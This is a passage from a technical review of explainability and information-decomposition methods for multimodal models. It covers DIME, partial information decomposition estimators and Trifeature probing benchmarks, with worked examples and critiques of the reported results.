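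Computing the averages takes N² runs of the model for N sampled examples, and LIME requires new averages for each of its S altered inputs. Lyu and colleagues store the N² outputs once and recompute only those that involve the altered input. Explaining one modality then takes about S × N additional runs instead of S × N². With N = 100 and S = 1,000, that is 100,000 runs instead of 10 million.

### The synthetic task

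Hessel and Lee's synthetic labels depended only on a dot product, which is pure interaction. Lyu and colleagues added separate effects. They generated each example as follows:

1. Draw two vectors, u and v, each with ten numbers. Every number comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Add up all 20 numbers and the dot product, which gives s = Σuᵢ + Σvᵢ + Σuᵢvᵢ.
3. Discard the example if s lies within 0.01 of zero.
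4. Label it 1 if s is positive and 0 if s is negative.

They generated 100,000 examples and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. A small four-layer network reached 97.3% accuracy on the test set.

A version with two numbers per vector shows why the sums are the separate effects and the dot product is the joint one. Let u = (2, −1) and combine it with two different vectors v:

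| v | Sum of u | Sum of v | Dot product | s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −2 − 1 = −3 | −2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 | 1 |

In both rows, the sum of u contributes 1 and the sum of v contributes 0, so the change of label comes entirely from the dot product. Each number in v has mean zero, so the dot product averaged over all possible v is 2 × 0 + (−1) × 0 = 0. It also averages to zero over all possible u when v is fixed, so it meets DIME's condition for g₁₂.

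In the full task, the sum of u, the sum of v and the dot product each have a variance of 10, so the three parts matter equally. A classifier that used only the two sums would be right roughly 80% of the time. The network is right 97.3% of the time, so it must also use the dot product.

### How closely DIME matched the known effects

Lyu and colleagues ran DIME on 1,000 test examples. They took the numbers in u as the correct explanation of u's separate effect, since setting uᵢ to zero lowers the sum by uᵢ. For the joint effect, the correct explanation is the list of products uᵢvᵢ. With u = (2, −1) and v = (−1, 1), the correct explanations are (2, −1) for u's separate effect and (−2, −1) for the joint effect.

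Within each example, they calculated the correlation between the ten weights in an explanation and the ten correct values. A correlation of 1 means that the two lists have the same pattern, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The averages were:

| Vector altered | Correct values | DIME, separate part | DIME, joint part | Plain LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | uᵢ | 0.982 | 0.027 | 0.700 |
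| u | uᵢvᵢ | −0.001 | 0.960 | 0.627 |
| v | vᵢ | 0.979 | −0.003 | 0.675 |
| v | uᵢvᵢ | −0.003 | 0.947 | 0.654 |

DIME's explanations matched the effects they were meant to capture and had almost no correlation with the others. Lyu and colleagues conclude that plain LIME can't explain either kind of effect accurately.

That comparison is a little unfair to LIME, which estimates the total effect of each number. For uᵢ, the total is uᵢ + uᵢvᵢ. These two terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so a perfect estimate of their sum would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each. LIME's correlations of 0.63 to 0.70 are not far below that. It seems to have estimated the total reasonably well, and its scores are low mostly because it doesn't split that total into separate and joint effects.

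Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so the 0.960 would be unchanged if DIME had made every joint weight ten times too large. The experiment tests whether DIME ranks the weights correctly within each part, but not whether it measures how much each part matters. The same data could have been used to test this too, since the three parts have equal variance.

This gap matters because Lyu and colleagues compare the sizes of the weights when they use DIME on real models. They explained 100 answers by MDETR, which has 99.7% accuracy on CLEVR, and averaged the five largest weights in each explanation. For the image, the interaction weights were more than four times as large as the separate weights. For the text, the separate weights were about 60% as large as the interaction weights. They concluded that MDETR relies mostly on interactions. This is plausible for CLEVR, where most questions are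 hard to answer without both inputs, but the synthetic results don't validate comparing the sizes of the weights.

### Checks on CLEVR and VQA

CLEVR and VQA 2.0 have no known correct split between separate and joint effects, so Lyu and colleagues tested whether DIME's explanations changed when they should. In 100 examples from each dataset, they replaced the question with another about the same image and compared the image explanations for the original answer before and after the replacement. They measured the change by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of weights have the same proportions.

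| Dataset and model | Change in the image's separate effect | Change in the image's part of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, MDETR | 0.005 | 0.295 |
| VQA 2.0, LXMERT | 0.001 | 0.808 |

The small changes in the separate effect are weak evidence, because the formula almost guarantees them. DIME averages that effect over N sampled questions, so any one question has only about 1/N of the weight. The larger changes in the interaction are consistent with DIME having isolated it, but a noisy explanation would also change. Repeating the procedure with the same question would show how much of the change is noise.

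Lyu and colleagues also asked five people with some knowledge of machine learning to judge 52 of LXMERT's answers to VQA questions. The participants decided whether each answer came mainly from the text, the image, the interaction, or a mixture of separate and joint effects. They saw plain LIME explanations first, then DIME explanations. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.18 to 0.57.

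Everyone saw DIME second, so some of the gain may come from looking at the same examples twice. Agreement also doesn't prove that the participants were right, since they could agree on the wrong cause if DIME's maps were consistently misleading.

### The labelling rule and the trained network

Even on the synthetic data, the correct values describe the labelling rule, but DIME explains a network that only approximates it. The network mislabels 2.7% of the test examples, and its score may differ from s even when its label is right. A low correlation is therefore harder to interpret than a high one, since a value of 0.6 could come from errors in either the network or DIME, while at 0.98 both must be close to the expected pattern.

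The labels also don't determine the scale of the network's score s, so two networks can agree on every label and still have different correct splits. The labels depend only on the sign of s, and s³ always has the same sign. Suppose that x comes from the image and y from the text, and that each is either −1 or 2. The score x + y takes the values −2, 1, 1 and 4, and has no interaction. Its cube takes the values −8, 1, 1 and 64, which give the same labels, but going from (−1, −1) to (2, 2) it has an interaction of 64 − 1 − 1 − 8 = 54.

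Changing the scale can also remove an interaction, as when taking the logarithm of a product turns it into a sum. DIME's use of logits is a reasonable convention, but analyzing probabilities instead may give a different split between separate and joint effects.

DIME also needs a score that varies gradually. Lyu and colleagues tried it on a symbolic question-answering model that outputs only an answer. They scored that answer 1 and all others −1. DIME often failed to produce a meaningful explanation because altering the input didn't change the answer.

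Finally, the two "modalities" are just lists of numbers, so the network doesn't have to recognise an object or understand a sentence. Each number in u interacts with exactly one number in v, whereas the word "table" may interact with thousands of pixels in a photograph, and LIME has to divide the picture into regions before it can explain anything. The synthetic results support DIME's method of splitting a score, but they don't test its maps over photographs.

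### When image and text are correlated

DIME averages over every combination of the sampled images and texts, most of which are mismatched. This is harmless in the synthetic data, where u and v are independent and any combination could occur. In VQA, however, the questions depend on the pictures, so DIME's averages include unrealistic pairs, such as a question about the colour of a bus with a picture that has no bus.

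A small example shows how correlation affects the split. Let x and y each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose that they agree in 90% of real pairs. One can average over all four combinations equally, as DIME does, or over real pairs only. Among real pairs with x = 1, the average of y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For the pair x = 1, y = 1, the same formula then gives these results:

| Model | Averages over | Overall mean | Effect of x | Effect of y | Interaction |
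|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | All combinations | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | Real pairs | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −1.6 |
| xy | All combinations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| xy | Real pairs | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Averaging over real pairs gives a misleading result for x + y. The average for x = 1 already includes most of the effect of y, so the formula counts that effect twice and then subtracts it as an interaction that the model doesn't have. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, proved that averages over real pairs give the split they define as canonical only if the inputs are independent. Hessel and Lee cite earlier statistical work that recommends averaging over all combinations instead.

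Averaging over all combinations also has a drawback for xy. DIME attributes the whole output of 1 to the interaction, although the output already averages 0.8 across real pairs. If x and y always agreed, the model would output 1 for every real pair, and DIME would still attribute all of it to an interaction. That attribution correctly describes how the model would respond if image and text were independent, but it doesn't explain any variation between real examples, because the output would be the same for all of them.

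The generalised functional ANOVA, a statistical method for dependent inputs, avoids both problems in this example. It uses the real distribution but requires the interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of x alone or y alone. For x + y, it gives separate effects of 1 and no interaction. For xy, it gives a mean of 0.8 and an interaction of 0.2. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives an explicit form of this split for continuous inputs, but assumes that no combination of values within the allowed range is close to impossible. Photographs and captions are unlikely to satisfy this assumption, since most captions would almost never accompany a given photograph.

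If some combinations never occur, the pairs that do occur may not determine the split between separate and joint effects. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, two bits are always equal. In the other, the two bits are never both 1. On the three remaining pairs, a XOR b has the values 0, 1 and 1, but so does a + b, so the interaction in XOR can't be distinguished from two separate effects.

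DIME still gives a definite answer in such cases because it runs the model on the missing pairs. Suppose a always equals b in the data, and each value is equally common. For the pair (1, 1), DIME finds an interaction of ¼ in a model that computes a AND b, and −¼ in one that computes a OR b. The two models differ only on pairs that never appeared in training. With real images and texts, DIME's split may similarly depend on the model's outputs for pairs that make no sense.

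*MULTIVIZ* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure of interaction that doesn't require these averages, mainly to reduce computation, since DIME would need N³ model runs for three modalities. The measure is the derivative of the score with respect to a word, differentiated again with respect to the image. This second derivative is zero for an additive model. For s, it is 1 for numbers in the same position, uᵢ and vᵢ, and 0 for numbers in different positions.

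The second-derivative measure, when calculated at a real example, depends only on how the model responds to small changes in that example. But it does not estimate the separate effects, and it can miss interactions in networks made of piecewise-linear units, where the second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

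## 2023 onwards: data built from unique, redundant and synergistic information

DIME splits a model's score, so its results depend on the scale of that score. Information theory can avoid this dependence by measuring how much the image and text narrow down the answer. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) generated data with known amounts of unique, redundant and synergistic information and tested whether two estimation methods could recover them. Other groups have since tested their own methods in similar ways. The results are hard to judge, partly because researchers disagree about how to define these kinds of information.

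### Three equations for four quantities

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The result of a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, so an image that shows the result carries one bit of information about it, and an unrelated image carries none.

Let X₁ be the image, X₂ the text and Y the answer. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed partial information decomposition, which divides the information about Y into a redundant part R, a part unique to each modality, U₁ and U₂, and a synergistic part S:

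- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S
- I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

Anyone who knows the distribution of the data can calculate the left-hand sides, but three equations can't determine four unknowns. Adding the last two and subtracting the first gives

R − S = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y)

so the data determine only the difference between redundancy and synergy. Raising both by some amount and lowering both unique parts by the same amount leaves all three equations true. Researchers therefore have to define one of the parts themselves, and the equations then give the rest.

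Williams and Beer defined redundancy, R, using the surprise of an answer y, log₂(1/p(y)), which is higher for rarer answers. For each answer, they calculate how much the image alone reduces this surprise on average, do the same for the text, and keep the smaller amount. R is the average of these smaller amounts over all answers.

This definition compares amounts of information but ignores the content of that information. Harder, Salge and Polani argued in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) that it doesn't fully capture redundancy. *Partial Information Decomposition*, from the documentation of the information-theory software package dit, credits them with the identity axiom, which requires the redundancy to equal I(X₁; X₂) when the answer is the pair (X₁, X₂). For independent inputs, that value is zero.

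*Quantifying unique information* (2013), by Bertschinger and colleagues, starts from unique information instead. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains their idea with a character, Alice, who has access to only one of the inputs. If her input has unique information about the answer, she must be able to prove that it contains something the other input lacks. On this view, unique information should depend only on how each modality separately relates to the answer, not on which images occur with which texts.

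To calculate it, one considers every distribution q(x₁, x₂, y) that has the same image-answer probabilities and the same text-answer probabilities as the real distribution p. Within those limits, q can pair images with texts in any way. Then

- U₁ = the minimum over q of I_q(X₁; Y | X₂)
- S = I_p(X₁, X₂; Y) − the minimum over q of I_q(X₁, X₂; Y)

where I_q(X₁; Y | X₂) is the information that the image adds once the text is known. Synergy is thus the information that disappears under the least informative pairing. If image and text have identical statistical relations to the answer, one allowed q makes them always equal, so neither has any unique information. Liang and colleagues adopted this definition.

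### Four cases on fair bits

The two bits from earlier, a in the image and b in the text, show where the definitions agree. All values are in bits.

| Answer | Image alone | Text alone | Both | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, where b is a copy of a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, where b is independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a XOR b, independent bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
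| (a, b), independent bits, Williams and Beer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (a, b), independent bits, Bertschinger and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three cases have the same answer under any definition that keeps every part non-negative. For the copied bit, R is at most 1 because R + U₁ = 1, and at least 1 because R − S = 1, so R = 1. When only a matters, R + U₂ = 0, so both are zero and U₁ must be 1. For XOR, neither modality alone has any information, which leaves only synergy.

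For the pair (a, b), the equations require only that R = S and U₁ = U₂ = 1 − R, so R can be anything from 0 to 1. Under Williams and Beer's definition, each of the four answers has a surprise of 2 bits. Knowing a leaves two equally likely answers, which reduces the surprise to 1 bit, so a supplies 1 bit about every answer, as does b. The smaller of the two amounts is therefore always 1 bit, which gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

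The answer (a, b) determines both a and b, so the only q allowed under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues is the real distribution. Once b is known, a still adds one bit, and likewise for b once a is known. Each modality therefore has one unique bit, with no redundancy or synergy.

The two definitions also disagree on an example from Williams and Beer, in which two binary inputs are never both 1 and each of the three remaining combinations has a different answer. Williams and Beer's measure gives 0.58 bits of redundancy, because either input can narrow three equally likely answers to two, although the two inputs rule out different answers. The other definition gives 0.25 bits, which is the mutual information between the inputs.

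This is a practical problem for benchmarks in which the modalities contribute independently. Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier to output both the digit in an image and the number in a text, with all 100 combinations equally common. Calculated correctly, Williams and Beer's measure would give log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of redundancy, 3.3 bits of synergy and no unique information. A designer would expect 3.3 bits of unique information from each modality, so the benchmark would mark the correct calculation wrong.

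Such a benchmark therefore has to either state which definition of unique, redundant and synergistic information its true values are based on, or score only the information in the image, the text and both together, on which all definitions agree. Tests on copied bits, single relevant bits and XOR can find errors in an estimator, but they can't show which definition it uses.

The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues seems better for measuring modality contributions, since two independent facts aren't redundant just because they are equally informative. But it doesn't settle how to divide information among more than two modalities. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no decomposition for arbitrarily many inputs can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity axiom while keeping every part non-negative. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) notes that researchers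 had not agreed on how to measure the parts.

### Synergy without interaction

Synergy also differs from the cross-modal interaction that EMAP and DIME measure. Suppose the image supplies a number v and the text a number w, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the answer is whether v + w is positive. The score v + w is additive, so it contains no interaction. Yet v and w each carry only 0.28 bits about the answer on their own, and together they carry the full bit. The two numbers relate to the answer in the same way, so neither has unique information, which leaves 0.28 bits of redundancy and 0.72 bits of synergy.

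The redundancy arises even though v and w are independent. The same happens with a AND b on independent fair bits, which has 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. A 0 in either bit makes the answer 0, so both bits can supply the same information about the answer. A large redundant part therefore doesn't show that the image and text depict the same thing.

### Recovering planted amounts

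Liang and colleagues built two estimators. CVX clusters the images and texts, represents each candidate q as a table, and finds the best one with a convex solver. It is exact for the clustered data, but each variable can have only about 100 values. BATCH uses neural networks to construct q from batches of 256 examples, so it also works on continuous data.

Both estimators recovered the exact values for AND, OR and XOR on two fair bits. Liang and colleagues then tried a harder task. They drew three random vectors of 50 numbers each, z₁, z₂ and a shared vector z_c. One fixed transformation turned z₁ and z_c into the first modality, and another turned z₂ and z_c into the second. A noisy nonlinear rule produced a yes/no label from one or more of the vectors. Four datasets were supposed to contain only one kind of information:

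| Label depends on | Reference value | CVX | BATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_c | R = 0.58 | R = 0.16, S = 0.05 | R = 0.29, U₁ = 0.02, U₂ = 0.02 |
| z₁ | U₁ = 0.56 | U₁ = 0.16, S = 0.05 | U₁ = 0.30 |
| z₂ | U₂ = 0.54 | U₂ = 0.17, S = 0.05 | U₂ = 0.30 |
| z₁ and z₂ | S = 0.56 | R = 0.07, U₂ = 0.01, S = 0.14 | R = 0.11, U₁ = 0.02, U₂ = 0.02, S = 0.15 |

The estimators always identified the main kind of information, but their values were about a quarter to a half of the reference values. The estimators were not necessarily wrong, because the reference values are upper limits and the true totals could be much closer to the estimates. Liang and colleagues trained models on each dataset, took the best test accuracy, and converted it to bits with the bound I ≤ log₂(accuracy) + 1, rather than calculating the reference values from the labelling rule. For an accuracy of 75%, the bound gives 0.58 bits.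 But if the inputs allow a prediction with exactly 75% confidence on every example, and yes and no are equally common, they carry only 0.19 bits.

The split between kinds of information is also uncertain. Liang and colleagues divided each total according to which vectors the label used, and counted the combination of z₁ and z₂ as pure synergy. But the labelling rule averages transformed numbers and checks whether the result passes a threshold, much like the rule v + w > 0, where each input alone gives some information about the label. So the 0.07 to 0.11 bits of redundancy that the estimators found in this dataset may well be real.

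Six more datasets mixed the vectors. In one, the label used all of z₁ and half each of z₂ and the shared vector z_c. The reference values were U₁ = 0.25 and S = 0.25, with no redundancy, even though the label used part of z_c. BATCH estimated R = 0.04, U₁ = 0.09 and S = 0.06. In another, the label used half of z₂ and half of z_c, so it should have had no synergy, but CVX estimated more synergy (0.05) than redundancy (0.03) or unique information (0.04). Clustering may have caused this, because two imprecise copies of a shared fact can be more informative together than one, which counts as synergy even if the original copies were redundant.

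The problems of scale are worse on natural data. For VQA 2.0, CVX gave R = 0.79, U₁ = 0.87, U₂ = 0 and S = 4.92, a total of 6.58 bits. For CLEVR, the total was 6.19 bits, of which 5.16 were synergy. But according to the paper's appendix, only questions with yes/no answers were kept, and a yes/no answer can't carry more than one bit. BATCH gave totals of 0.49 and 0.06 bits for the same datasets. Synergy was the largest component with both estimators, but its share for VQA 2.0 was 75% with CVX and 33% with BATCH. Liang and colleagues recommend using the estimates mainly to determine which kind of information is largest, and these results support little more than that.

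### Estimates for single examples

CVX and BATCH produce one set of values for a whole dataset. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (Yang, Wang and Hu, 2025) introduced LSMI, which produces values for each example. The information that an input x gives about the answer y in one example is log(p(y | x)/p(y)). This is negative if x makes the correct answer seem less likely, so the smaller of two such values is a poor measure of overlap.

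Yang and colleagues drew on an approach that Finn and Lizier had developed in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018). They write the information as h(x) − h(x | y), where h(x) = −log p(x) and h(x | y) = −log p(x | y), and apply the minimum to each term separately:

r = min(h(x₁), h(x₂)) − min(h(x₁ | y), h(x₂ | y))

The three equations then give the other parts for that example. To test the method, Yang and colleagues added a little noise to pairs of bits and compared three estimators. The table below lists values in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats) and omits estimates under 0.02.

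| Rule | True value | CVX | BATCH | LSMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | S = 0.693 | S = 0.692 | S = 0.690 | S = 0.691 |
| OR | R = 0.215, S = 0.347 | R = 0.210, S = 0.342 | R = 0.200, S = 0.322 | R = 0.215, S = 0.345 |
| XOR mixed with NOT | U₂ = 0.347, S = 0.347 | U₂ = 0.338, S = 0.346 | U₂ = 0.257, S = 0.381 | U₂ = 0.336, S = 0.347 |

LSMI comes very close to the true values, although these follow the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues and LSMI defines redundancy differently. For OR on noiseless bits, LSMI's formula for r gives a redundancy of 0.39 nats and leaves each modality with −0.17 nats of unique information. The match in the table therefore can't come from the two definitions being equivalent. The added noise may explain it, because it changes h(x) and h(x | y) and so affects which modality supplies the minimum.

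The definitions also give different results for the pair (a, b). For this pair, h is one bit for each input, and h(x | y) is zero because the answer determines both bits. The redundancy is therefore one bit, as in Williams and Beer's definition, and so is the synergy. This difference does not appear for any of the rules in the table.

In a second test, which used mixtures of normal distributions, Yang and colleagues varied the correlation between the two modalities for a given answer but kept each modality's own relation to the answer unchanged. Under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, this should change only the synergy. Yang and colleagues report that LSMI followed the true values closely, while CVX and BATCH showed the right trends but diverged from them. In a third test, each example had only one kind of information, and the researchers mixed the examples in chosen proportions,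 such as a quarter unique and three quarters synergistic. CVX and BATCH again misjudged the synergy.

LSMI is also much faster than BATCH. On Food-101, a dataset of meals with images and text, it took about 8 minutes, while BATCH took more than 16 hours. LSMI also gives values for individual examples, which can reveal cases that a dataset average would hide. For one Food-101 example with no usable image, it estimated 6.1 nats of unique text information and −1.5 nats of redundancy, which means that the image on its own made the correct answer seem less likely.

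The estimates depend on the trained model as well as the data. Yang and colleagues trained versions of one model on the same videos with sound, varying the layer at which it combined the two. They found 1.24 nats of redundancy and 1.45 of synergy with fusion at the input, and 2.34 and 0.18 with fusion after four layers. The total information was 3.42 nats in both cases. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) examines how the interactions in data relate to the information that models acquire from them.

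### Planted weights in a regression task

Bits and class labels are convenient for checking estimators, but many models predict a continuous quantity. Ma and Yu (2025), in *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition*, built a regression model called PIDReg that calculates the four parts during training and uses them to weight its inputs. They tested it on data with adjustable weights. Three independent normal variables, which they call R, U₁ and U₂, serve as hidden causes. One network turns R and U₁ into the first modality, and another turns R and U₂ into the second. The target is

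Y = w_r tanh(R) + w_u1 sin(U₁) + w_u2 sin(U₂) + w_s U₁U₂ + noise

Ma and Yu tried five settings. Three had no unique terms and split the weight between synergy and redundancy as 0.75 and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.25 and 0.75. The other two gave a weight of 0.8 to one of the unique terms and 0.1 each to redundancy and synergy. They plot the estimates but don't list the values. They report that the estimated ratio of synergy to redundancy rose with the ratio of the weights, and that the estimated unique parts were near zero when their weights were zero.

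This tests only whether estimates come in the right order, because the weights aren't amounts of information. With both weights at 0.5, the product U₁U₂ contributes about two and a half times as much variance to Y as tanh(R) does, so even a perfect estimator shouldn't be expected to return equal synergy and redundancy.

PIDReg also assumes that its internal representations and the target are jointly normally distributed, which makes the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues practical to calculate. But under that assumption, two inputs that are each independent of the target must also be jointly independent of it, so the XOR pattern can't occur. PIDReg may detect milder forms of synergy, but a good result on these five settings doesn't show that it would detect a purely synergistic answer.

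### From planted bits to vision-language models

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, wanted to apply the decomposition to the internal vectors of existing vision-language models without training anything new. They cluster a model's text vectors, image vectors and output vectors, then search for the least informative q. A general convex solver is slow for this because its cost can grow with the cube of the table's size. They replaced it with a procedure that alternates between two steps:

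1. Take the current probabilities of the image-text pairs and divide them equally among all the answers.
2. For each answer, rescale the rows and columns of this table until they match the real image-answer and text-answer probabilities.

For a AND b, the best q makes the two bits always equal. The procedure starts with a probability of 0.167 on each of the mismatched pairs, (0, 1) and (1, 0). This probability falls to 0.114 after one round and 0.079 after two. As it approaches zero, the synergy approaches the correct 0.5 bits. *Computing the Unique Information* had already derived an alternating algorithm for the same optimisation problem in 2017.

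Amit and colleagues tested their version on AND, XOR, a copied bit and two cases with a single relevant bit. They report that their plotted estimates agree with the true values, although they describe AND as having little redundancy and some unique information. Under the definition they use, AND has 0.31 bits of redundancy and no unique information.

They then reduce the decomposition to a single score for each modality, its share of the unique information:

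C₁ = U₁ / (U₁ + U₂)

The score ignores redundancy and synergy, so for XOR it is 0/0. To validate it, Amit and colleagues drew two independent normal variables and combined them by several rules. For X₁ + X₂ and X₁ × X₂, they report contributions of about 50% each, as they expected. But in both cases the two inputs relate to the output in the same way, so the exact unique information of each is zero and the score is again 0/0. The 50% can only come from small errors that clustering or numerical approximation introduced equally for both inputs.

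They also tested X₁ + 10X₂ and X₁ + 100X₂, and found that the score shifted toward X₂. That is the right direction, but the exact score doesn't change gradually with the weights. Whenever X₂ has the larger weight, even if the weights are 1 and 1.01, X₂ can be shrunk and mixed with noise until it has exactly the same relation to the output as X₁. X₁ therefore has no unique information, and the exact score is 0% for X₁ and 100% for X₂, which is a poor description of an almost equal sum.

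Amit and colleagues applied the score to four vision-language models. The table gives the text's share as a percentage, and the rest is the image's share. The task in NLVR2 is to judge whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs.

| Model | VQA | GQA | ScienceQA | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 53.6 | 56.4 | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 60.9 | 58.3 | 53.3 | 65.2 |
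| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.2 | 57.9 | 54.2 | 52.4 |
| BLIP | 55.5 | 54.6 | 52.9 | 53.8 |

The paper interprets the VQA and GQA values as evidence of balanced integration, and SmolVLM's high text share as a sign of its small image encoder. Both interpretations are possible, but the synthetic tests give little reason to trust them, since the method also produced a score near 50% when neither input had any unique information.

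Their own perturbation test raises further doubts. With normal inputs, the average text share was 57.4%. Replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered it only to 52.3%, and shuffling the words raised it to 61.2%. Adding noise to the images raised the image's share from 42.6% to 44.9%. These results are possible because the score concerns the model's output rather than the correct answer, and meaningless text can still affect an output, so a text share above 50% doesn't show that the model obtained anything useful from the text.

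Tests with planted bits show that the fitting procedure can find the right decomposition from a small table of probabilities. They don't test whether a few clusters preserve the relevant content of a model's vectors, or whether content labelled as text or image came from that modality. In a model such as LLaVA, attention mixes image information into the text vectors, so the decomposition may attribute to the text a colour that came from the image.

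Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't always identify the modality a model uses. If b is a copy of a, the decomposition correctly gives one bit of redundant information and no unique information for all four models in the earlier two-bit example (image only, text only, AND and OR).

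## 2023 to 2026: planted factors show what a representation keeps from each modality

A trained model's internal vectors may not contain all the information in its data. To find out what a model keeps, researchers generate inputs from a list of factors, such as the shape, texture and colour of an object. They give both modalities the same value for some factors (shared factors) and draw others separately for each modality (private factors). They train a model on the pairs without labels, freeze it, and train a linear probe on its vectors to predict each factor. If the probe does no better than chance, the model has either lost the factor or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

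### Trifeature

Hermann and Lampinen created Trifeature in 2020 to study which features image networks learn. Each picture shows one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours, which gives 1,000 combinations. Later researchers turned it into a multimodal benchmark by giving a model two pictures at a time and treating each as a modality, so the benchmark contains no text.

Dai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *HRIL*, used 800 of the combinations for training and 200 for testing. They drew each training combination three times, with the shape rotated by up to 45 degrees and placed at random, and formed 10,000 training pairs and 4,096 test pairs. The benchmark has three tests:

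- **Shared factor:** the two pictures have the same shape but independent textures, and the probe has to name the shape. Chance is 10%.
- **Private factor:** the pairs are the same, but the probe has to name the texture of one picture. Chance is again 10%.
- **Joint factor:** a fixed mapping links the texture of the first picture to the colour of the second, for example stripes to red. The model trains only on pairs that follow the mapping, and the probe then has to judge whether a pair follows it. Chance is 50%.

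The joint test is meant to measure synergy, since neither picture alone shows whether the pair follows the mapping. Wen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *InfMasking*, ran the same three tests and added two methods to the comparison. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training method | Shared (chance 10) | Private (chance 10) | Joint (chance 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRIL | 99.7 | 92.6 | 82.3 |
| InfMasking | 99.9 | 90.6 | 77.0 |
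| CoMM | 99.9 | 86.8 | 71.4 |
| MAE | 99.8 | 82.4 | 50.1 |
| FactorCL | 99.8 | 62.5 | 46.5 |
| Cross+Self | 99.7 | 86.9 | 50.0 |
| Cross | 100.0 | 11.6 | 50.0 |

Cross only matches pairs, as CLIP does. Cross+Self also matches two altered versions of the same picture. FactorCL is designed to learn shared and private information separately, and MAE is trained to fill in hidden parts of the input. CoMM, InfMasking and HRIL fuse the two pictures into one vector during training. CoMM matches the fused vectors of two altered versions of a pair, and also matches each picture's own vector to the fused ones. InfMasking also hides random parts of each picture's features before fusion, and trains the resulting fused vector to match that of the complete pair.

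Every method keeps the shape, so the shared test hardly distinguishes them. The private test separates Cross from the rest, and only the three fusion methods beat chance on the joint test. The order of those three is less certain than their lead over the others, because joint scores varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 3.5 points for CoMM, 4.2 for InfMasking and 1.6 for HRIL.

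### Why matching pairs loses private factors

A model that matches pairs has to tell true pairs from wrong ones. The ideal score for this is the pointwise mutual information,

log [p(x₁, x₂) / (p(x₁) p(x₂))]

which compares how often two inputs occur together with how often they would do so by chance. In the first two Trifeature tests, two pictures of the same shape are ten times as likely to form a pair as they would be by chance, and pictures of different shapes never form one. The textures are independent, so p(t₁, t₂) = p(t₁) p(t₂), and they contribute log 1 = 0. An encoder that outputs only the shape can therefore compute the ideal score.

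This makes texture useless for matching. One reason a model would also remove it is that cosine similarity compares vectors of a fixed length, so encoding texture leaves a smaller share for shape. Suppose both vectors of a true pair devote 80% of their squared length to the shape and 20% to their textures, which point in unrelated directions. Their similarity is 0.8, but it would be 1 without the textures, so training favours dropping them. Cross+Self keeps texture because two altered versions of one picture share it, which makes it useful for matching them.

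Dai and colleagues prove a general version for more than two modalities. Let q be the shared factor and Z a representation that is sufficient for matching every pair of modalities and contains nothing beyond what q provides. Then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; q)

for any label Y, so Z carries no more information about the label than the shared factor does. If Y is a private texture that is independent of the shape, the right side is zero. The theorem assumes that the representation has already discarded everything except the shared factor, so it describes what follows from that loss but doesn't show that training causes it. The 11.6% score for Cross is better evidence that this happens in practice, at least for two images.

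### What the joint test measures

A model can score 50% on the joint test even if its representation records both the texture and the colour perfectly. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so if the representation stores the two facts in separate numbers, the probe's output is a texture effect plus a colour effect. Suppose that half of the probe's pairs follow the mapping and that all mismatches are equally common. Each texture and each colour then appears as often in matching pairs as in mismatched ones, so giving weight to either doesn't help a standard linear probe, and it scores 50%.

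The two classes are probably equally common, because one reduced version of HRIL scored 50.0% in all five training runs, as a model that always gave the same answer would on balanced classes. Wen and colleagues note that the 50% chance level describes random guessing and doesn't imply that the classes are balanced.

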